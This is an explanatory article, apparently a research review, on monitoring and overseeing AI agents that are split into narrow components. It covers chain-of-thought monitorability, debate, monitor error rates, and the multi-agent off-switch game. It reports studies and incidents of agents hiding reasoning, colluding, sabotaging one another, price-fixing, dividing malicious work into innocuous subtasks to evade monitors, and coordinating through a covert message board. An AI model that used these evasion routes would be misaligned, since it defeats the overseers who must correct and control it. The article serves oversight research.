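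Errors in a real system are unlikely to be independent, especially if the same model answers every question. In that case, the chance that all 50 answers are right could be anywhere from 50%, if each answer is wrong in a different 1% of runs, to 99%, if they are all wrong in the same 1%. They might all be wrong together because the model misunderstands the original question, for instance. Correlated errors can therefore make a chain of answers more reliable overall, although the rare failures affect every answer at once.

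Correlated errors do more damage to checking. Suppose a reviewer checks all 50 answers and catches nine errors in ten. The chance of a correct result rises from 61% to 95%. A second, equally good reviewer who misses errors independently of the first raises it to 99.5%. But if the second reviewer is a copy that misses the same errors, the chance stays at 95%, however many more copies are added.

Shi and colleagues measured how much these errors overlap. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.60. A model and a group of people scored 0.41. People provide a more independent check on a model than another model does, but they still make many of the same mistakes.

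The same problem arises when the answers are pieces of evidence rather than links in a chain. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If each paper doubles the odds that the system is not scheming, ten independent papers multiply those odds by 1,024. But if all ten depend on the same untested assumption about how such systems behave, together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single paper. Someone who judged the papers one at a time could approve all ten and still end up far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods for combining answers do not handle this satisfactorily.

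A result can also be wrong because a subtask is missing. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with full confidence but never created a subtask for solving the puzzle. The invoice assistant's double payment is similar, since no component checked whether a payment for the same invoice was already on its way to the bank.

Finally, checking the pieces is useful only if the result depends on them. A language model can write out plausible steps and then give the answer it would have given without them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question prevents this. The paper compared three methods. In the first, the model reasoned freely before answering. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text.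 In factored decomposition, the third method, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the rest, and then combined the answers.

Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning, meaning that the written steps had the most influence on the answer, but it also produced the fewest correct answers. Free reasoning had the opposite result, and the method with one continuous text came between them on both measures. A likely explanation is that a model answering a subquestion in isolation cannot fit its answer to a conclusion it was already likely to reach, but also lacks context that would help. The experiment covered four sets of questions and one model from 2023, so the size of the trade-off may well have changed. For an auditor, a somewhat less accurate system could still be the better choice if its steps explain its answers.

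### Finding the wrong answer

At a more lenient passing mark, nine of the 25 false claims in Ought's film experiment passed every step. In eight of these cases, the judges did not notice that crucial evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its controversial reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. They were convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotes from the review, which could not show that evidence was missing.

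Help from a model can make people worse at finding its errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the model divided the question and filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit these and answer the rest. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5%. It rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini answered correctly when working alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. The loss matters more than the gain for an overseer, whose job is to catch the model's mistakes.

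How the work was divided helps explain the fall. On one set of questions, about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of forming their own. It is unclear from Shi and colleagues' records whether participants were randomly assigned to conditions, so differences between the groups may account for part of the effect. Xu and colleagues had found no such fall on their smaller set of questions. They suggest this was because participants answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but they describe an interface that showed those answers.

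Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward a model for work that reviewers approve, the model learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect this even from models that aren't trying to deceive anyone. A reviewer who caught 90% of errors in a trial could catch a much smaller share after the model is trained further, and the 95% in the calculation above would be too optimistic.

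### Obfuscated arguments

People can't check every node of a very large tree. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way for them to check only a few. Two AI systems defend opposite answers. When one presents an argument with several steps, the other disputes one step, and the debate continues about that step alone until it reaches a point small enough for a person to judge. A person might then settle a question with thousands of nodes by judging a single one, as long as the honest debater can find the flaw.

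In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes described a way for this to fail, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without either side knowing where it is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but still be unable to identify the wrong step.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides all the number's possible factors into 50 ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these 50 statements is false. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no publicly known method could find them in a reasonable time. If the honest debater has to attack one of the statements, it can only guess, and if just one is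 false, it will be wrong 49 times out of 50.

In this example the honest debater could win by presenting the test. The problem is more serious when the honest debater's own reasons are as hard to check as the argument it opposes. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because that would also reject long arguments that are sound.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since proposed two replies. Their 2023 proposal, doubly-efficient debate, lets the honest side win with a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent that can use far more. It applies to problems where the honest side can set out its solution in a manageable number of steps that a person could check. That excludes many of the cases that worried Barnes, where nobody knows such a solution.

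In their 2025 prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. An honest estimator no longer has to locate the error. It could give each of the 50 statements a 98% chance of being true. If the statements were independent, the chance that all of them are true would then be only 36%. A prover that doesn't know where the error is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

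The proof that this works requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the verdict much. Long chains of steps are often unstable. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of being true, the conclusion is probably false, but if each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has a 95% chance of being true. Few people could tell a 98% step from a 99.9% step by reading it. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, still list debate among the methods that cannot yet combine uncertain, correlated answers.

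## Reading the reasoning and actions of a single component

Judging every answer takes people's time, so companies also use monitors, usually other language models, to watch their agents. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read that as well as the actions. Splitting an agent should make its actions easier to monitor, because a component with a narrow job has fewer legitimate things to do. But a narrow job may also leave the monitor little reasoning to read.

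### Writing down what is normal

In version one of the invoice assistant, almost any single action could be innocent. The agent may have good reasons to search old invoices, write to a new address or pay a new account. A broad job can also make bad behaviour look legitimate. In one experiment, GPT-4o monitored an agent whose job was to get a secret out of another model. The agent ran a program for finding weaknesses in Linux systems, but GPT-4o did not flag this because it judged that it could be part of the job.

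The Payer's only job in version two is to make one payment per approved invoice, to the account on file, for the amount of the order. If the Payer tries to open the mailbox, there is no innocent explanation, whereas version one opens it every day. A developer can turn most of these limits into code that blocks forbidden payments. The monitor can then concentrate on payments that are allowed but unusual, such as one for a third invoice in a week from a supplier who normally sends one a month.

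Even a good monitor mostly raises false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose the Payer takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags nine bad actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only 8% of the 109 alerts are real. If *p* is the share of actions that are bad, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

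$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Because *p* is so small here, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. A perfect catch rate would add one real case to the alerts, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 90 useless ones. The table uses invented but plausible rates to show how the list of expected actions could change the result.

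| What the monitor has to go on | False-alarm rate | Bad actions caught | Alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to flag anything suspicious | 1% | 9 of 10 | 109 | 8% |
| A list of expected suppliers, accounts and amounts | 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 19 | 47% |
| The same list, but without part payments, which make up 2% of actions | 2.1% | 9 of 10 | 219 | 4% |
| The same list, with every part payment accepted | 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 17 | 41% |

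So a tighter list helps only if it covers the unusual but legitimate cases, and every exception makes misconduct easier to hide. For example, a coordinator could split a refused payment into two smaller ones and pass them off as part payments.

The reduction in false alarms comes from the list, not from dividing the agent. If five components take 50,000 harmless actions in total and their monitors wrongly flag 1%, a reviewer gets 500 false alarms, the same number as from one agent whose monitor has the same error rate. A developer could write a similar list for version one's payment tool, but the split makes it possible to write one for everything else the Payer does.

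Real monitors differ widely in their miss rates and false-alarm rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of which contained misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Monitors were best at detecting violations of safety rules and permissions, which are also what a list of expected actions covers best. However, when they had to quote evidence for their verdicts, as an auditor might well want, they raised many more false alarms on harmless samples in this category.

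Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to recognise insecure code. Training cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, with a 3% false alarm rate, but it then missed 86% of the coding samples in which a model had exploited a loophole in its task. A monitor trained on the Payer's known faults could similarly miss a fault that nobody had anticipated.

### Three tests of monitorability

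Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that it depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, honest reasoning in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French. The reasoning has to contain enough to predict the property, but it doesn't have to describe everything that happens inside the model.

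Their set of tests, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counts as 13 evaluations in 24 environments, uses three methods.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Add something to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D, and compare runs with and without it | Signs that the addition influenced the answer |
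| Process | Set a problem with only a few known routes to the answer, such as finding a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels | A theorem or formula the model must have used |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result shows whether the model misbehaved, such as code tests that no honest program should pass | Evidence of the misbehaviour |

The score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags (TPR) by the share of other cases that it leaves alone (TNR):

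$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. In process tests only TPR counts, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model skipped the theorem. Guan and colleagues chose this measure so they could compare models that misbehave at different rates, since the score doesn't depend on that rate. But the clerk's workload does depend on how often the model misbehaves. The first monitor in the Payer example scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89, although 11 of every 12 of its alerts are false.

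Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least the difference, so the monitor gets full marks for TPR if it flags at least

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

of the runs that end in the hinted answer. This is lenient. If the model actually follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint is responsible for 94% of those runs, and a monitor could miss a quarter of them without losing a mark.

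### Reasoning compared with actions

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an earlier study of coding agents by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that a monitor could catch cheating far better from the reasoning than from actions and outputs alone. Guan and colleagues found the same pattern in wider tests. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, reasoning alone gave much better predictions than tool calls and final answers alone, and seeing everything generally worked best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and monitorability was generally low when the monitor saw only actions or short reasoning.

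However, OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a test of whether models agree with users' moral judgments to please them. During OpenAI's own training runs, text in an agent's final response occasionally fooled the monitors, so giving a monitor more to read does not always help. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's agents.

In a different kind of test, monitors also caught more when they could see an agent's reasoning. Agents received a software task and a secret side task, and had to complete both without alerting a monitor that knew only about the first. The monitors' thresholds allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time without its reasoning and 80% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% without its reasoning and 78% with only summaries of it.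 The runs with visible reasoning covered fewer tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Problems with the tests

The hint tests can use only questions on which the hint reliably changes the answer. Out of 90 competition mathematics problems, between 54 and 62 did not meet this requirement, depending on which of three DeepSeek models was tested. Different models' scores are therefore based on different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the tests OpenAI has released, explains that developers should choose the questions with one set of responses and calculate the score with another, because a hint may seem to work on some questions only by chance.

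Some of the "impossible" coding tasks can be solved. The tests limit a program to less than the length of a known solution, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved one problem in 93 characters under a limit of 96. Since the test counts every success as cheating, a monitor that correctly found nothing wrong would be marked wrong.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises a more basic problem with intervention tests. A monitor is supposed to detect outcomes that would not have happened without the intervention, but researchers can observe only what happened in each run. When the intervention is a hint, they can estimate how many answers it changed but can't tell which ones.

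The outcome-property tests are the most relevant to an overseer, despite their labelling problems. If a model's reasoning mentions a professor's hint, the monitor learns something useful about the answer, but the same model's reasoning may still omit a diverted payment.

### When the task is too small to need reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The first is that the model may need to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and it can feed a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and reading it again. Long sequences of dependent steps therefore have to go through the text. The second is that a model may write out its reasoning from habit on easier tasks. This is much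 less reliable, because the model can also do those tasks without writing out its reasoning.

A component with a small task is more likely to fall into the second group. The best evidence comes from Flaky-tools, a test by Guan and colleagues in which the tools fail or vital information is missing. To misbehave, the model only has to claim that it finished the job. The monitors missed genuine cases in this test, whereas nearly all the misses the researchers examined in the other outcome-property tests seemed to be labelling errors. The researchers suggest that such a simple lie probably needs no reasoning. Most of GPT-5's misses as a monitor in the side-task experiment were similar. The agent could work out an answer in its reasoning and then write only a number or a few words to a file.

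The Payer is in much the same position. Once it has an approved invoice, it has little to work out, so it could pay the wrong account after one line of reasoning or none. Its actions are still easy to check against a list. The Reader is harder to monitor because choosing between two accounts in an email takes some judgment, but perhaps not enough for it to write a paragraph of reasoning.

Hard tasks don't guarantee readable reasoning either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of CoT necessity and shows that monitoring can fail at each of the lowest three. A model may need to write some reasoning to reach its answer and still leave out the part a monitor is meant to detect.

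### When the component does not know the purpose

Suppose the coordinator is trying to divert money. It has the Matcher list suppliers that have been inactive for a year, then has another component prepare a change of bank details for one of them. The Matcher's reasoning about the search may be long and completely honest, but it cannot reveal the plan because the Matcher was given no information about it.

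*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) offers a way to make this precise. It considers how much a model's reasoning *Z* reveals about its output *O* beyond what the prompt *X* already reveals, written *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*), and argues that monitoring the reasoning can help only if this quantity is above zero. The same notation can describe the purpose *G* behind a task. If *X* includes everything the component has read, and the component knows about *G* only from *X*, then

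$$I(Z; G \mid X) = 0.$$

A perfect monitor that has read the component's inputs learns nothing more about the purpose from the component's reasoning. In practice, the reasoning might still help, because the component could notice a suspicious pattern in its inputs that a weaker monitor missed.

Both drawbacks of splitting, shorter reasoning and missing purposes, are inferences. No published experiment appears to have compared how well monitors do when the same job is run by one agent and by several narrow components. The side-task experiment found no convincing link between how long a task was and how easy it was to catch misconduct, but it had only six main tasks and nine side tasks. It also gave every agent its secret goal directly, so it could not test what happens when a component doesn't know the goal.

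If the inferences are right, a company should assign most of its reasoning monitors to the coordinator, which makes the hardest decisions and is the component most likely to have information about why a task exists. The Reader's reasoning would also be worth monitoring, because the Reader has access to injected text. Korbak and colleagues note that models that follow a prompt injection often write openly that they are acting on a website's instructions. The Reader's reasoning can therefore reveal an injection even if the Reader has no information about the payment.

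Developers can also get a component to write more. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This took more computing power and sometimes slightly reduced ability, a tradeoff they call the monitorability tax. A narrow job may suit a small model well, which would keep the tax low. Developers can instead question the component after it acts, for instance about whether it did anything "sketchy". Monitors then did better, especially when the original reasoning was brief. OpenAI adds that most of the improvement came from the reasoning models wrote before answering, and less from the answers. Neither method can reveal the purpose of a task if the component had no information about it.

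### How training changes the text

Readable reasoning is partly a by-product of how developers currently train models, and Korbak and colleagues describe several ways it could be lost. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or looking acceptable. They might reward final answers in a way that also changes the reasoning, since the same model writes both. They might also adopt designs that let a model reason at length internally. If developers reward only correct results, the reasoning can drift away from ordinary language, as messages between components can.

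Guan and colleagues deliberately caused some of this damage. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, with some of it eventually reduced to single filler words such as "Weasel", and its monitorability fell sharply. They penalised another model for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating on its reward, and its monitorability dropped on only one of the 13 evaluations. A developer who ran only a few of these evaluations could easily have missed the damage.

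A model might also hide its reasoning on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how well 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. They succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less when they reasoned for longer, and one small model lost more than nine-tenths of its control during further training. This is a slight disadvantage for narrow components, since short reasoning seems easier to control.

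These scores are less clear evidence of whether a model can evade a monitor. A model that can write in lowercase on request may not be able to conceal a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control and monitorability in 12 models depended on the instruction and the monitoring test used.

### What developers reported in late 2026

The outlook for monitorability worsened during 2026. Guan and colleagues had followed two large training runs and found no lasting loss of monitorability. But the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make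 models monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without writing anything down, and some design changes have the same effect. The study also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can increase a model's control over its reasoning text, whereas the March results had shown a decrease in one model. OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but both suggest that monitoring will become harder.

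For a divided agent, this trend would affect the smallest tasks first. As models handle more steps internally, a job that produces a page of reasoning today may produce a sentence next year, and jobs that already produce only a sentence of reasoning may produce none. Training could reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to evade a monitor.

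Monitors may also come to rely on evidence from inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstruction will be poor. Anthropic, where they work, now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

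These tools could be especially useful for narrow components such as the Payer, which has internal activity to translate even when it writes no reasoning. However, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every statement in the description is true. A company that uses a model over the internet also usually has no access to its internal activity. And translating the Matcher's activity wouldn't reveal why the coordinator wanted a list of inactive suppliers.

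## Behaviour that no single component shows

A monitor can miss a problem even when no component conceals anything. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each sees only its own part of the system's data. If both spend at the same moment, the total is $105,000, although each purchase alone is within the budget. Database engineers call this write skew. The invoice assistant's double payment happens in much the same way.

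Splitting the budget evenly would prevent the overspending, but it would also stop B from ever making its purchase. Sterling's remedy is to let agents propose changes but not make them. A central component called the meta-agent sees the whole shared state (all the data the system tracks) and checks each proposal against invariants, rules that must always hold, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". If both agents ask to spend, the meta-agent approves one request and refuses the other. The program's types determine which part of the state each agent can read, and they give agents no way to change the state directly.

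Each decision adds one permanent entry to a log. For a refusal, the entry includes the invariant that the proposal would have broken. An auditor of the invoice assistant would therefore find the refused payment of 12,400 euros, which a log of completed payments would leave out.

Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, even if the agents' proposals come from errors or an attacker. The proof applies to the design, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs. The proof also covers only the invariants someone has written down correctly.

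The design came out of a billing problem in Arizona's AHCCCS health-care programme. A patient with no positive drug test for more than 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days, but after a relapse the limit is one every seven days. Suppose a patient has a detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test the same day. A billing agent with the patient's old status would classify the second test as covered, but the relapse has moved the patient to the stricter limit, so the test comes too soon. Detecting this requires combining the billing, laboratory and clinical records.

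### The limit on a partial view

In the budget example, agent A's purchase looks the same in A's log whether or not B is buying too, so a monitor that sees only that log has to treat the two cases alike. The same limit applies to any monitor, however capable, when two situations look the same to it.

Let *P*(*v*) be the probability that the monitor sees view *v* when the system behaves properly, and *Q*(*v*) the probability when it misbehaves. If the monitor flags the views in a set *F*, its false-alarm rate is *P*(*F*) and its detection rate is *Q*(*F*). Then

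$$Q(F) - P(F) = \sum_{v \in F} \big(Q(v) - P(v)\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |Q(v) - P(v)|.$$

The sum over *F* is largest when *F* contains exactly the views that are more likely under misbehaviour. Since *P* and *Q* each add up to 1, those positive terms come to half the sum of the absolute differences. The right-hand side is the statistical distance between *P* and *Q*, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Flagging at random doesn't help, because a random rule is an average of fixed ones.

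Suppose the two agents get a new $100,000 budget every quarter. In a normal quarter exactly one of them buys, A half the time and B the other half, but in a bad quarter both buy.

| What the monitor reads | Normal quarter | Overspent quarter | Statistical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's log | A purchase half the time | Always a purchase | 0.5 |
| Agent B's log | A purchase half the time | Always a purchase | 0.5 |
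| Both logs together | One purchase | Two purchases | 1 |

If a monitor that reads only A's log flags every purchase, it will catch all the overspending but also raise false alarms in half of the normal quarters. A monitor that reads both logs can catch all the overspending without any false alarms. Adding a second monitor for B's log doesn't achieve this unless somebody compares the two monitors' alerts, which combines information from both logs.

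The distance can also be zero, as when the coordinator has the Matcher list inactive suppliers the same way for an annual clean-up as for a planned theft. A monitor of the Matcher's log that flags 30% of these searches will catch 30% of the thefts and wrongly flag 30% of the clean-ups. The whole system's log also contains the later change of bank details and the payment, so the distance there is larger. It may still be below 1, because a genuine supplier can return after a year with a new bank.

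### When each agent would wait for approval

A group can also lack a property that each of its members has. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible. In their game, each of two agents can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other agent is off.

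In their illustration, the AI systems of two rival countries both detect a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is the first system's payoff.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. But if it expects the second system to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both systems may therefore act without approval, and neither would gain by changing its choice alone. It is also stable for both to wait, and that outcome is better for everyone. The example proves that corrigible systems can end up bypassing people, but it doesn't measure how often they would.

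The problem can also arise when the agents are not rivals, as in one company, and all want the same outcome. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the value of their actions together is the sum of the separate values. The result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from that sum. In one of their examples, an agent waits for approval if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it relies on its own estimate rather than the judgement of a person who sometimes errs. The agent expects a value of 0.4, so it waits. If the other agent's action adds 0.15 to that value, the total becomes 0.55 and the agent acts without approval.

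The values of payments in the invoice assistant aren't always additive either, since paying the same invoice twice isn't worth twice as much as paying it once. A developer who tested each component with the others switched off would not find such problems. Still, the model assumes that agents calculate expected payoffs consistently, which language models may not do.

### Teams that lose a shared constraint

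*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, they had to write business proposals for situations based on US enforcement cases, such as a regional bank seeking higher profits. In the other two, they had to write software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection that included false stories, and the false stories attracted more views. The other had to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

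With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed principles that Anthropic has published for its models. For the software, it depended on the share of false stories recommended and sepsis cases missed. Single agents refused to write some of the proposals, which earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without being told which system wrote them also rated the single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

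The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents responsible for financial projections or web searches did their tasks without considering those concerns. Some agents then ignored the colleagues who objected and left them off emails. In one run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation program devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. Its reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

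With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in a team, but the ethics gap between the two settings stayed the same. GPT models mostly showed no such gap, although GPT-4.1 already scored low as a single agent and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the required format. Training individual models better can therefore help a great deal, but a developer can't assume it will fix the team's behaviour.

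These teams divided the work but did not divide permissions to match, since the coding agents shared a codebase. A stricter split might make the first problem worse, because an agent that receives only the figures for a financial projection cannot tell that the plan behind them is illegal.

### Scattered facts and conflicting instructions

Limiting what each agent knows can also lead to worse decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as in hiring or buying property. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. Single agents with all the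 facts were right nearly every time. The experimenters arranged the facts to mislead the group, so ordinary decisions should suffer less. However, least authority also deliberately divides information among agents.

In another experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. An auditor reading one seller's log would see it match a competitor's price, which an honest seller might also do. The auditor would have to compare the sellers to detect the price-fixing, and even then it may look like ordinary caution.

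Sometimes agents' actions add up to harm even though the agents don't coordinate. In a test with a shared job queue, agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One such program might have caused little trouble, but similar models tend to choose the same tactic at the same time.

Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote software that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. A monitor could have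 detected the sabotage from one agent's log, but an auditor would have needed all three sets of instructions to find the cause, because each set was reasonable on its own.

### Two incidents outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the group had Claude divide the work into subtasks that looked harmless, then assigned them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the harm in the separate subtasks. Anderson also cites an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that followed individual agents failed against tasks divided this way. The attackers avoided detection by dividing the work into small tasks, which is supposed to make oversight easier.

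In the second incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they used an internal service intended for something else as a message board. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the messages without realising what they were, and that the agents later set up the board again. They shared methods through it, and at least one agent justified continuing partly by saying that its peers were doing the same.

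A diagram of the intended interfaces would not have included this channel, and a limit on the size of official messages would not have restricted it. However, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show that a working monitor would have missed the messages. It is also unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour, since Anderson notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

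OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models that turned to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI also plans to train models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

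### Overseeing the whole system

One way to address these problems is to have somebody judge the assembled result. Shen and colleagues scored the finished proposals and ran the finished software, and found faults that the agents' own reviewers had let through. This works if the result exists before it can do harm. A company can test a program before releasing it, but the invoice assistant's payments take effect one at a time, before anyone can review them together. The reviewer also has to understand the result, and may miss a flaw hidden in a long argument.

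Another approach is to enforce limits on shared state, as Sterling does. This prevents the overspending instead of detecting it. It would also prevent the double payment, and a cap on requests would protect the job queue. Price-matching is harder to prevent, because a rule against it would also forbid ordinary competition.

A monitor can also detect more by keeping a history. Suppose the two agents in the budget example overspend in every quarter of a bad year, while in a normal year purchases in different quarters are independent of each other. A monitor that reads A's log for a year and flags purchases in all four quarters catches every bad year and wrongly flags 1 in 16 normal years, or about 6%. The statistical distance rises from 0.5 to 0.94. The longer history helps only because each quarter's log contains some evidence. It would not help if the Matcher's searches looked exactly the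 same in honest and dishonest years.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on teams of agents that repaired software in a shared codebase. In one attack, a single compromised agent tried to insert a vulnerability, and in the other, two agents colluded. One defence, the monitor, judged each action separately, while another, the guardian, also kept a history. The dual-model defence had a second model summarise tool results before the agent read them.

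| Defence | Attacks by one compromised agent that succeeded | Attacks by two colluding agents that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
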